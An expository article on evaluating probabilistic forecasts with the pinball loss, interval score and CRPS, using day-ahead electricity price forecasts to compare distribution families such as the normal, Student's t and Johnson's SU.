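# Scoring density forecasts with the pinball loss and using it to choose a distribution family

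## Density forecasts, quantiles and the choice of a distribution family

The pinball loss, or quantile loss, is a penalty that compares a forecast quantile with the value that later occurs. Averaging it over many quantile levels gives a score for a whole density forecast, which is a probability distribution for a quantity not yet observed. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as densities, and risk managers forecast the future value of a portfolio the same way. Most people who make density forecasts first choose a distribution family, such as the normal or Student's t, which is a formula with adjustable parameters. One way to make that choice from data is to compare the families' average pinball losses.

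Electricity prices make a good running example because they jump, go negative and behave differently from one year to the next. In Germany, the auction for the next day's power closes at noon, and the 24 hourly prices come out an hour later (Abramova and Bunn, 2020, *Forecasting the Intra-Day Spread Densities of Electricity Prices*). A trader therefore has to bid without knowing tomorrow's price for the 8 p.m. hour. A single best guess is of limited use to her because her losses depend on how far the actual price might differ from it.

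### From the density to a quantile

Suppose her forecast for that hour is a normal distribution with a mean of 90 euros per megawatt-hour (€/MWh) and a standard deviation of 20 €/MWh. The worked examples below also use these invented figures.

The *density* is the bell curve. The area under it between two prices is the probability that the outcome lands between them, which is 0.15 for €100 to €110. The height of the curve is not a probability. The *cumulative distribution function*, F, gives the probability of a price at or below x, so F(100) = 0.69. The *quantile function* is the inverse of F. It takes a quantile level τ between 0 and 1 and returns the price q at which F(q) = τ.

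On a plot of F, the 90% quantile is the price at which the curve reaches 0.9. For a normal distribution, it can also be calculated by hand. The 90% quantile of the standard normal is 1.2816, so the trader's is 90 + 1.2816 × 20 = €115.6. The trader is stating a 90% chance that the price will be no higher than that. For a continuous distribution, all three functions contain the same information, so a computer can calculate any one of them from another.

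### Families and what their parameters control

Fitting a family means choosing its parameter values from past data. The *location* parameter shifts the distribution along the price axis, and the *scale* parameter stretches or squeezes it. Some families also have a *skewness* parameter, which can make one side longer than the other, and a *tail weight* parameter, which controls how much probability is far from the centre. The normal family has only location and scale parameters, so all normal distributions are shifted and rescaled versions of the same bell curve.

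The Laplace distribution also has two parameters, but it has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Student's t adds a third parameter, the degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails, and with very many the distribution is practically normal. Both the Laplace and the t are symmetric, while skew-t distributions allow asymmetry. There are several versions of the skew-t, and a common one stretches the t on one side of its peak and compresses it on the other.

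Johnson's SU gets its flexibility by bending a normal variable. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, use it for Spanish day-ahead prices. Their formula amounts to a short recipe: draw Z from a standard normal and set

y = a + b · sinh((Z + ν)/δ),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows roughly exponentially away from zero. A positive ν gives a longer right side and a negative ν a longer left side. As δ increases, the distribution approaches the normal. (Ciarreta and colleagues write τ for δ, a letter that quantile levels need.) The constants a and b follow from the other parameters in such a way that μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

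Replacing Z with the normal quantile in the recipe also gives the quantiles, because sinh preserves order. With μ = 90, σ = 20, ν = 1 and δ = 2, the constants are a = 71.85 and b = 30.74, and the 90% quantile is 71.85 + 30.74 × sinh(2.2816/2) = €115.0.

That is almost exactly what the normal gives. The table extends the comparison to all five families, each with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20. Both t distributions have 5 degrees of freedom. The skew-t is the stretched kind, with 60% of its probability above the peak, and the Johnson's SU is the one just described.

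| Family | Parameters | Can be skewed | Tails | 90% quantile (€) | 99% quantile (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | no | light | 115.6 | 136.5 |
| Laplace | 2 | no | heavier, fixed | 112.8 | 145.3 |
| Student's t | 3 | no | heavy, adjustable | 112.9 | 142.1 |
| Skew-t | 4 | yes | heavy, adjustable | 113.8 | 148.8 |
| Johnson's SU | 4 | yes | between normal and t, adjustable | 115.0 | 150.0 |

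At the 90% level, the families' quantiles lie within €3 of one another, and the normal gives the highest. At the 99% level, they span more than €13, and the normal gives the lowest. A trader who cares only about the 90% quantile could reasonably ignore the choice of family, as long as the mean and the spread are right, but the choice matters for a trader who has to withstand the worst evening in a hundred.

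Parameters with the same name do not always have the same meaning. In Johnson's SU as Ciarreta and colleagues write it, the location parameter is the mean, while in their other four-parameter candidate, the sinh-arcsinh distribution, it is the median. A distribution with no skew has a skewness parameter of 0 in Johnson's SU but 1 in the skew-t that *Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (2022) describes. It therefore makes little sense to compare families parameter by parameter, but their quantiles can be compared because they are all in euros.

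A forecaster can rule out some families before comparing any. Abramova and Bunn modelled the difference in price between two hours of the same day, which can be negative, so they ruled out two families defined only for positive values. This left seven four-parameter candidates: two versions of Johnson's SU, three skew-t distributions and two skew power exponentials, which are skewed relatives of the normal.

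There is some reason to use a distribution other than the normal for electricity. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) cites a 2018 comparison by Gianfreda and Bunn in which Johnson's SU distribution fitted electricity data significantly better than the normal did. Raw Spanish prices also seem non-normal at first sight. For 2020 to 2024, Ciarreta and colleagues report a mean of €92.66, a median of €82.00 and a skewness of 1.23, whereas a symmetric distribution would have a skewness of zero.

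But those figures pool five very different years. The average price was about €34 in 2020 and €168 in 2022, and the skewness of individual years ranged from −0.41 to 1.06. Prices pooled from calm and volatile years would look skewed even if each day's price came from a symmetric distribution. The family has to suit the distribution of tomorrow's price given what the trader knows today, and a histogram of past prices is a poor guide to that distribution.

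The usual way to include what the trader knows is GAMLSS (generalized additive models for location, scale and shape), which Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005) introduced. GAMLSS lets explanatory variables such as the wind forecast or expected demand shift every parameter of the chosen family, each through its own equation, whereas ordinary regression lets them shift only the mean. The equation for the scale σ usually predicts log σ, which keeps σ positive. Suppose log σ is 3.0 on a still day and rises by 0.05 with each extra gigawatt of forecast wind. Then σ is about €20 on the still day and about €24.5 when four more gigawatts are forecast. The family stays the same, but its parameters, and so the predictive distribution, change daily.

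### One outcome per forecast

The quality of a density forecast can be judged only on average over many cases. Suppose tomorrow's 8 p.m. price turns out to be €130. Under the trader's normal forecast, a price that high or higher had a probability of 2.3%, but this one outcome does not show whether the forecast was bad. A correct forecaster who stated the same distribution every evening would see such a price about eight times a year. The trader cannot repeat the evening to see what else might have happened, because the next day brings different weather and a different predictive distribution. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) make the point formally in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, where the true distribution is hypothetical and any evaluation has to use only the stated distributions and the outcomes.

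Two properties of the forecasts affect those averages. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 90% of prices over many evenings should fall below the stated 90% quantiles. *Sharpness* is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being sharp. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases, each time drawing a number m from a standard normal, to represent the current state of the weather, and then drawing the outcome from a normal with mean m and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees m and states that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores m and always states the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are well calibrated by the usual check, since their central 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7%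 of the outcomes, respectively. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. An electricity price forecaster who issues the same histogram of past prices every morning is like the climatological forecaster. The histogram's probabilities may be accurate over the years, but they don't help anyone decide what to bid today.

The opposite failure, stating too narrow a distribution, is worse. If the true standard deviation is €20 and the trader states €5, her 90% intervals look precise but contain only about 32% of the prices. Bosse (2025), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, therefore treats sharpness as desirable only if the forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

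Ranking forecasters requires a single number that reflects both properties, and a score provides one. The CRPS is a score for whole distributions, and lower values are better. In the simulation it averaged 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one, although the two could not be distinguished by the coverage of their intervals.

### Proper scores

Not every plausible formula will do. Write S(F, y) for the penalty when the forecaster states the distribution F and the outcome is y, and S(F, G) for the expected penalty when outcomes really come from G. A score is *proper* if

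S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

so that no other forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F = G. This is the convention that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, follow. Older work often treats scores as rewards and turns the inequality round, as do Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

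A forecast of a single event shows what goes wrong when a score is not proper. Suppose a trader knows that the price will exceed €100 with probability 0.3. Her employer penalises her by the absolute difference between her stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the price exceeds €100 and 0 if not. If she reports 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but if she reports 0, it is only 0.30. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that a forecaster always minimises this expected penalty by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the true probability. Squaring the difference removes this incentive, because her expected penalty is then 0.21 if she reports 0.3 and still 0.30 if she reports 0.

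Statisticians have used improper scores for whole distributions in serious work. One published criterion for choosing between models adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the forecast variance. This can reward overconfidence, although penalising both error and spread seems sensible. If the true distribution has a mean of €90 and a standard deviation of €20, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 400 + 400 = 800, while a forecast of €90 with certainty has an expected penalty of only 400.

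Gneiting and Raftery show that rewarding a forecast by the height of its density at the outcome also fails. With the same true distribution, the honest forecast scores 0.014 on average, and a narrow spike at €90 scores nearly 0.020. The logarithm of the density gives the log score, which is strictly proper.

Under an improper score, a wrong distribution family can beat the right one however long the record grows, and more data only makes the mistake look more certain. A proper score rules this out, but it guarantees less when every candidate is wrong, as is normal with real prices. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can then rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the score has to suit the forecast's use.

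The trader has five fitted families and, say, a year of 8 p.m. prices that she did not use to fit them. Each family supplies 365 predictive distributions, one per evening, and she scores all five families against the same 365 prices. Using the same evenings matters because some days are much harder to forecast than others, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases are not directly comparable. She then averages each family's daily scores and chooses the family with the lowest average. The pinball loss requires only the quantiles of a predictive distribution, which every family in the table can supply.

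## The pinball loss for one quantile

Write q for a forecast of the quantile at level τ and y for the outcome. The pinball loss is

L(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q,

L(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

The pinball loss is the distance between forecast and outcome multiplied by a weight, which is τ if the forecast was too low and 1 − τ if it was too high. Suppose a forecaster states 20 as the 90% quantile, so τ = 0.9. If the outcome is 15, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and if it is 25, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The loss is nine times as large when the forecast is 5 too low as when it is 5 too high, which suits a quantile that the outcome should exceed only one time in ten.

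If we fix the forecast at 20 and plot the loss at level 0.9 against the outcome, we get a lopsided V that touches zero at 20. The loss rises by 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above 20 and by 0.1 for each unit it is below. At level 0.1 the left arm is steeper, and at level 0.5 the arms are equally steep and the loss is half the absolute error. If we instead fix the outcome and plot the loss against the forecast, the V is mirrored, so the left arm is steeper at level 0.9.

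The loss has the same units as the outcome. The 90% quantile of the electricity trader's normal forecast was €115.6. A price of €130 gives a loss of 0.9 × 14.4 = €12.9, and a price of €100 gives 0.1 × 15.6 = €1.6.

Useless forecasts can pass the simpler check of counting how often prices fall below her stated quantiles. If she states a 90% quantile of €10,000 on nine evenings out of ten and −€10,000 on the tenth, 90% of prices will fall below it. With prices near €90, the pinball loss would be about €1,000 on each of the nine evenings and €9,000 on the tenth.

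### Names and conventions

The loss has collected several names. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, uses "check function", after the shape of the graph, while Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, use "tick" and "lin-lin" loss. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, prefer "asymmetric piecewise linear scoring function". Many authors also squeeze the two lines of the formula into one,

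L(q, y) = (1{y < q} − τ)(q − y),

where 1{y < q} equals 1 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0 otherwise.

Some software doubles the loss. The documentation of *quantile_score*, a function in the R package scoringutils, defines the loss with a factor of 2, so the two losses in the first example become 1 and 9. Doubling has the small advantage that the loss at level 0.5 equals the absolute error. It doesn't change any ranking if every candidate's loss is doubled, but it can cause confusion when someone compares their results with published ones. The formula used here has no factor of 2.

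### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Let F be the true cumulative distribution function of the outcome Y. The expected loss of a forecast q is

E[L(q, Y)] = τ ∫ (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫ (q − y) dF(y),

where the first integral runs over outcomes above q and the second over outcomes below it.

Now raise q by a tiny amount ε. If the outcome is above q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q), the forecast has moved closer and the loss falls by τε. If the outcome is below q, which happens with probability F(q), the loss rises by (1 − τ)ε. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

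−τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q, F(q) − τ, is negative when F(q) is less than τ and positive when F(q) is greater. The expected loss therefore falls until q reaches the quantile at level τ and rises after that. If F has a density f, the second derivative is f(q), which is never negative, so the expected loss has no other local minima. The argument holds for any shape of F, including a normal distribution, a skewed one or one with two peaks.

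If an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, its 90% quantile is 90. At level 0.9, the expected loss of a forecast q is 0.9(100 − q)²/200 from outcomes above q plus 0.1q²/200 from outcomes below it.

| Forecast q | From outcomes above q | From outcomes below q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 4.5 |
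| 100 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 |

Even the best forecast here has an expected loss of 4.5, because nobody can predict the outcome exactly. A pinball loss means little by itself, since a loss of 4.5 could be terrible for a quantity that barely varies.

The curve is also flat near its minimum. A forecast of 85 has an expected loss of 4.625, less than 3% above the minimum. For small errors, the extra loss is roughly f(q)/2 times the squared error in the quantile, so halving the error cuts the extra loss to about a quarter.

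The same flatness makes it hard to tell distribution families apart at a single quantile level. Suppose the trader's normal distribution is correct. Stating its 90% quantile gives an expected loss of €3.51. The Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 90% quantile of €112.8, which is nearly €3 too low, but stating it adds only about 4 cents to the expected loss. That difference is hard to detect when the loss on a single evening can exceed €10.

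The sign of F(q) − τ also implies that if two forecasts are both too low or both too high, the one nearer the true quantile never has the higher expected loss. Ehm and colleagues call this order sensitivity. It doesn't extend to forecasts on opposite sides of the true quantile. For the trader's price, a forecast €10 below the true 90% quantile has an expected loss of €4.05, while one €10 above it has an expected loss of €3.86. The low forecast does worse because the density is higher below that quantile than above it.

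### When the minimum is unique and when it exists

The minimiser is unique unless F is flat at height τ. Arellano uses a variable that takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with probability 0.2 each. At level 0.4, every forecast from 2 to 3 has the same expected loss, 0.6, because F stays at 0.4 between those two values. All of these forecasts are 40% quantiles, and Koenker (2017) notes in *Quantile regression 40 years on* that the usual convention is to report the smallest. At level 0.25, the only minimiser is 2, because F jumps from 0.2 to 0.4 there and the derivative of the expected loss changes sign. The trader's five families each have a positive density everywhere, so F is never flat and the minimiser is always unique.

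The proof also assumes that the outcome has a finite mean. A Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom has such heavy tails that it has no mean, and the expected pinball loss is infinite whatever q is. Its quantiles still exist, but we can't find them by minimising the expected loss because every forecast has the same one.

Comparing the losses of two forecasts avoids this problem. For any outcome, their losses differ by at most the distance between the forecasts times the larger of τ and 1 − τ. The expected difference is therefore finite even when each expected loss is infinite, and it still favours the true quantile. A single forecast's average loss over a few hundred evenings from such a distribution would still depend heavily on the one or two largest outcomes.

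### A shopkeeper's costs

The pinball loss can also be a real cost. Suppose a shopkeeper orders a perishable good each morning before she knows the day's demand. She loses €9 for every unit she is short and €1 for every unit left over. If she stocks q units and demand is y, her cost is 9(y − q) when she runs out and q − y when she doesn't. This is ten times the pinball loss at level 0.9, so she should stock the 90% quantile of demand.

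She could reach the same answer by asking whether to order one more unit. With probability 1 − F(q) a customer will want it, which saves €9, and with probability F(q) it will go to waste, which costs €1. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as 9(1 − F(q)) is greater than F(q), so she should keep adding units until F(q) reaches 0.9. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, she should stock 90, at an average cost of €45 a day. If she stocks 50, the average demand, her cost rises to €125.

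With other costs, the right quantile level is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being one unit over. Equal costs give the median. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* also links the quantile level, in general terms, to the costs of predicting too little and too much, which may differ.

The match is exact only if costs are proportional to the size of the miss. If even a small shortage permanently loses a shopkeeper a regular customer, she has a different loss function. A shopkeeper's costs also identify only one quantile level. People who use the same density forecast for different decisions will care about different quantiles, which is one reason to average the loss over many levels.

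### From quantile regression to forecast scores

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, made the loss a standard statistical tool. They began with the known fact that a sample quantile is the number with the lowest total pinball loss over the observations. They then replaced that number with a linear function of explanatory variables. A trader could use their method to model the 90% quantile of the price as a + b × forecast demand, choosing a and b to minimise the total pinball loss over past evenings.

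Koenker recalls that the two of them started from a property of the fitted lines, which convinced them that the lines deserved to be called quantiles. If the equation includes a constant, about a share τ of the observations will lie below the fitted line. The number below the line differs from τ times the number of observations by at most the number of coefficients, provided that no more observations than that lie exactly on the line. With 365 evenings and three coefficients, a fit at level 0.9 must leave between 326 and 328 prices strictly below the line.

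Koenker traces the pinball loss back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. Regression by minimising absolute errors, which is the case of level 0.5, goes back to Boscovich and Laplace in the 18th century. Decision theorists knew by the 1960s that a quantile minimises this kind of loss, but as far as Koenker is aware, nobody had thought of fitting regressions for quantiles other than the median. Gneiting and Raftery credit three works published between 1999 and 2005 with proposing the loss as a measure of fit or of forecast performance.

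Quantile regression estimates one quantile at a time without assuming a distribution family. In a comparison of families, the fitted distribution supplies the quantile, and the pinball loss only scores it.

### Consistent losses and proper scores

A loss is *consistent* for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or its 90% quantile, if forecasting the true value of that feature always minimises the expected loss. It is *strictly consistent* if no other forecast does as well. Gneiting (2009) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the pinball loss at level τ is strictly consistent for the τ-quantile among distributions with a finite mean.

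A simulation by Gneiting shows that a mismatched loss can rank a poor forecaster above one who knows the true mean. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value on 100,000 days. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always stated the true mean for the next day. The "pessimist" stated 0.05 every day, and the "optimist" stated 5. Under squared error, which is consistent for the mean, the statistician averaged 5.07 and the pessimist 7.61. Under absolute error, the pessimist had the slightly lower average, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

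The pessimist did well because absolute error is consistent for the median, which in this simulation was less than half the mean. The statistician had correctly forecast the mean instead. When Gneiting added a forecaster who stated the true median each day, that forecaster had the lowest average absolute error, 0.86. The same problem would arise if the trader scored her 90% quantiles with the pinball loss at level 0.8.

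Consistency applies to forecasts of single numbers and corresponds to the propriety described earlier for whole distributions. Applying the pinball loss to the quantile at level τ of any predictive distribution gives a proper score for that distribution, as both Gneiting and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) point out. The score is proper because the true distribution has the true quantile, and no other quantile has a lower expected loss.

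But the score is not strictly proper, because it depends only on that one quantile of the distribution. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100 and one that spreads it evenly from 81 to 91 both have a 90% quantile of 90, so at level 0.9 they receive the same loss for every outcome. If the outcome is 50, both losses are 4, and if it is 95, both are 4.5, even though the narrow forecast gave both outcomes zero probability.

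The pinball loss at level 0.9 can't distinguish those two forecasts, however much data the trader collects. The loss at other levels can, such as 0.1, where the wide forecast's quantile is 10 and the narrow one's is 82.

### Other consistent losses for a quantile

The pinball loss is one of infinitely many consistent losses for the same quantile. Gneiting gives the general form, which rests on results by Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000. Choose any function g that never decreases, and set

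L(q, y) = (1{y < q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)).

Every loss of this form is consistent for the quantile at level τ, and under mild technical conditions no others are. Such a loss is strictly consistent if g is strictly increasing and g(Y) has a finite mean. The pinball loss is the case g(t) = t.

These losses work because an increasing function preserves order. If 90% of prices fall below €115.6, then 90% of the logarithms of prices fall below the logarithm of 115.6. The general formula is just the pinball loss after converting forecast and outcome to a new scale. (The mean has no such property, since the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.)

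With g(t) = log t, the loss depends on the ratio between forecast and outcome. At level 0.9, a forecast of 20 and an outcome of 25 give a loss of 0.9 × log(1.25) = 0.20, and so do a forecast of 200 and an outcome of 250. The pinball loss is 4.5 in the first case and 45 in the second.

Ehm and colleagues show that all these losses are weighted mixtures of very simple ones, each of which corresponds to a bet. Suppose a bettor can stake €1 on the price exceeding some threshold θ, and gets back €10 if it does. The bet is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 0.1, which means the 90% quantile is above θ. Someone who bets whenever their forecast q is above θ can err by losing the €1 stake or by missing out on a €9 profit. Dividing these regrets by 10 gives 0.1 and 0.9, the two weights in the pinball loss.

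The pinball loss is the sum of the regrets over all thresholds, weighted equally. For a forecast of 20 and an outcome of 25, the bettor wrongly stays out at every threshold between 20 and 25, with a regret of 0.9 at each, so the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A different g weights the thresholds unequally. The logarithm, for instance, gives most weight to thresholds near zero.

Ehm and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one consistent loss to another, although the choice can change the ranking of imperfect forecasts, as it can with proper scores. But there are decent practical arguments for using the pinball loss for electricity prices.

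The pinball loss depends only on the error y − q, so a €5 miss counts the same at any price level. Within the general form, only a straight line for g has this property, which leaves the pinball loss and its multiples. The pinball loss also works for negative prices, whereas using the logarithm for g doesn't. Its value is in euros and matches the costs of anyone who pays in proportion to the miss.

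Gneiting mentions a further requirement, that changing the units should not affect which forecast is best. The pinball loss meets it, because switching from euros to cents multiplies every loss by 100. But the logarithmic loss and a range of power functions for quantities that are always positive also meet it, so this requirement narrows the choice but still leaves several options.

Counting every euro equally is a drawback when price levels change a lot. The average Spanish price was about five times as high in 2022 as in 2020. If forecast errors grow with the price, an average pinball loss over both years will mostly reflect performance in 2022. A trader who cares about percentage errors, and whose prices never reach zero, could reasonably prefer the logarithmic version.

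### The interval score

Forecasters often publish an interval instead of a single quantile. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. More generally, a central interval that should miss the outcome with probability α runs from a lower end l, the quantile at level α/2, to an upper end u, the quantile at level 1 − α/2. The *interval score* is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,

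u − l if y is inside the interval,

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

The score always penalizes the width of the interval. If the outcome falls outside the interval, the score adds a penalty proportional to the outcome's distance from it. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

The interval score is the sum of the two pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α. If y is inside the interval, the lower end has a loss of (α/2)(y − l) and the upper end a loss of (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval's width, u − l. If y is above u, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score, (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u). The case below l works the same way.

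The trader's 80% interval runs from €64.4 to €115.6, so α is 0.2. If the price is €130, the pinball losses are 6.56 at the lower end and 12.93 at the upper end. Their sum is 19.5, and multiplying it by 2/α = 10 gives an interval score of 195. The interval score formula gives the same result by adding the width, 51.3, to the penalty, 10 × 14.37 = 143.7. By default, scoringutils multiplies the interval score by α/2, which undoes the scaling and returns the sum of the two pinball losses.

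Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 forecasts from a simulated process in which the uncertainty about the next value changes from step to step. They compared three kinds of 95% interval, all of which contained very close to 95% of the outcomes. Intervals based on the true quantiles had an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55, with the sign flipped so that lower is better. A fixed interval based on the long-run distribution had a width of 5.45 and an average score of 16.09.

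The third kind of interval minimised the average width subject to 95% coverage. Its average width was only 3.79 because it shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. It would have ranked first on coverage and width alone, but its score was 10.64, worse than that of the true quantiles, because its misses were larger. The published averages imply that outcomes outside these intervals were about 3.4 units away on average, compared with 2.8 for intervals based on the true quantiles.

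## Scoring a whole distribution by averaging over quantile levels

The interval score depends on only two quantiles of a forecast. To compare distribution families, the trader needs a score that also covers the middle of each distribution and more of its tails. She can get one by averaging the pinball loss over many quantile levels.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of quantile levels, such as 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and use the same set for every family.
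2. For each evening, invert the fitted cumulative distribution function F at each level to get the forecast quantiles.
3. When the price is known, compute the pinball loss for each quantile.
4. Average the losses over the levels, which gives one score for the evening.
5. Average those scores over all evenings.

In symbols, with K levels and n evenings, a family's score is

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ L_τₖ(Fᵢ⁻¹(τₖ), yᵢ),

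where L_τ is the pinball loss at level τ. The table works through steps 2 to 4 for the trader's normal forecast, with its mean of €90 and standard deviation of €20, and two possible prices.

| Level | Forecast quantile (€) | Loss if the price is €100 | Loss if the price is €130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.4 | 3.56 | 6.56 |
| 0.2 | 73.2 | 5.37 | 11.37 |
| 0.3 | 79.5 | 6.15 | 15.15 |
| 0.4 | 84.9 | 6.03 | 18.03 |
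| 0.5 | 90.0 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.6 | 95.1 | 2.96 | 20.96 |
| 0.7 | 100.5 | 0.15 | 20.66 |
| 0.8 | 106.8 | 1.37 | 18.53 |
| 0.9 | 115.6 | 1.56 | 12.93 |
| Average | | 3.57 | 16.02 |

If she stated this forecast on two evenings and the prices were €100 and €130, her average pinball loss would be €9.80.

The order of averaging doesn't change the final number, as long as every evening has the same levels. Averaging over levels first gives one score per evening, which the statistical tests need. Averaging over evenings separately at each level is also useful, because it shows at which levels one family beats another. *Distributional Modeling and Forecasting of Natural Gas Prices* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2021) plots the loss at all 99 percentiles as a line, which is usually bell-shaped.

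Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, arrived at a similar plot by considering flood protection. The cheapest height of protection, like the shopkeeper's order, is a quantile whose level depends on the ratio of two costs, here the cost of protection and the damage from a flood. Laio and Tamea observed that forecasters seldom know this ratio and that users with different ratios can rank the same forecasts differently, so they preferred to plot the average cost against the ratio. An equal-weight average over all levels reduces that curve to one number by treating every ratio as equally important.

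### Proper, but not strictly proper

The pinball loss averaged over any fixed set of quantile levels is a proper score. The true quantile minimizes the expected loss at each level, so the true distribution, which has the true quantile at every level, minimizes the expected average.

This works only because the true quantile at each level minimizes the expected pinball loss at that level. Gneiting and Raftery consider averaging the squared distance between quantile and outcome over all levels instead. That average equals the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance, which is the improper criterion described earlier.

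With finitely many levels, however, the score is not strictly proper, because it depends only on the quantiles at those levels. Suppose a second forecaster copies the trader's normal distribution up to €115.6 but spreads the top 10% of the probability evenly between €115.6 and €1,000. All nine deciles stay the same, so the two forecasts get the same score at any price. But the second forecaster gives a 9% chance of a price above €200, which is practically impossible under the normal distribution.

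With 99 percentiles, a forecaster can move the top 1% of the probability without affecting the score. The pinball loss on Berrisch and Ziel's grid of percentiles is therefore not strictly proper, although they describe both it and the CRPS that way.

Exact ties are unlikely to matter when comparing smooth families. For instance, two quantiles determine a normal distribution, so two levels are enough to make the score strictly proper among normal distributions. The more practical danger is that a family with poor quantiles beyond the last level can still score best, because the score leaves those quantiles out.

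### The CRPS and its two forms

As the levels become denser and evenly cover the range from 0 to 1, the average approaches an integral. Doubling that integral gives the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L_τ(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ.

Textbooks more often define the CRPS as a squared distance between two distribution functions,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where x runs over all possible prices. The function 1{x ≥ y} jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It is the cumulative distribution function that a forecaster would have stated if she had known the price in advance. At any single threshold x, the squared difference is the *Brier score*, which is the squared error of a stated probability, here the probability that the price is at most x.

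The bets in the previous section explain why the two forms agree. The pinball loss at level τ is the sum of a bettor's regrets over all price thresholds. If the forecast quantile is at or below a threshold x and the outcome is above x, the regret is τ. If the outcome is below x and the forecast quantile is above x, the regret is 1 − τ.

Now hold the threshold x fixed and add up the regrets over all levels instead. The forecast quantile is at or below x when τ is at most F(x), so the totals are

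∫₀^F(x) τ dτ = F(x)²/2 if x < y,

∫_F(x)¹ (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − F(x))²/2 if x > y.

The factor 2 in the first form doubles these to F(x)² below the outcome and (1 − F(x))² above it, which is the squared distance in the second form. Integrating over thresholds then gives the CRPS.

Suppose a forecast spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100 and the outcome is 50. Integrating the squared difference between the forecast's and the outcome's distribution functions gives 4.17 below 50 and 4.17 above it, so the CRPS is 8.33. The pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels is 4.17, half the CRPS.

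The second form also makes it easy to see why the CRPS is strictly proper. If the true distribution is G, stating F instead raises the expected score by

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. As with the loss at a single level, the argument requires a finite mean, but even distributions with very heavy tails usually have one. When Berrisch and Ziel fitted a Student's t to daily changes in the day-ahead gas price, they estimated 2.26 degrees of freedom. The variance of such a distribution is finite only above 2 degrees of freedom, but the mean needs only more than 1.

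### Computing the CRPS without a grid

There is a third way to write the score. If X and X′ are independent draws from F, and F has a finite mean,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

If a forecaster states one price with certainty, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The trader can therefore compare the CRPS of her density forecasts with the absolute error of a colleague's single best guesses. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tabular data, also notes this special case.

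For some families, the integral has an exact formula. If F is normal and z = (y − μ)/σ, then

CRPS(F, y) = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At a price of €130, z is 2 and the trader's CRPS is €29.06. Half of that is €14.53, compared with the €16.02 that she got from nine deciles.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) lists the families for which the R package has exact formulas. The list includes the normal, the Laplace and Student's t, but not Johnson's SU or the skew-t. For those two, the trader can use a grid of quantiles or simulate prices from the distribution.

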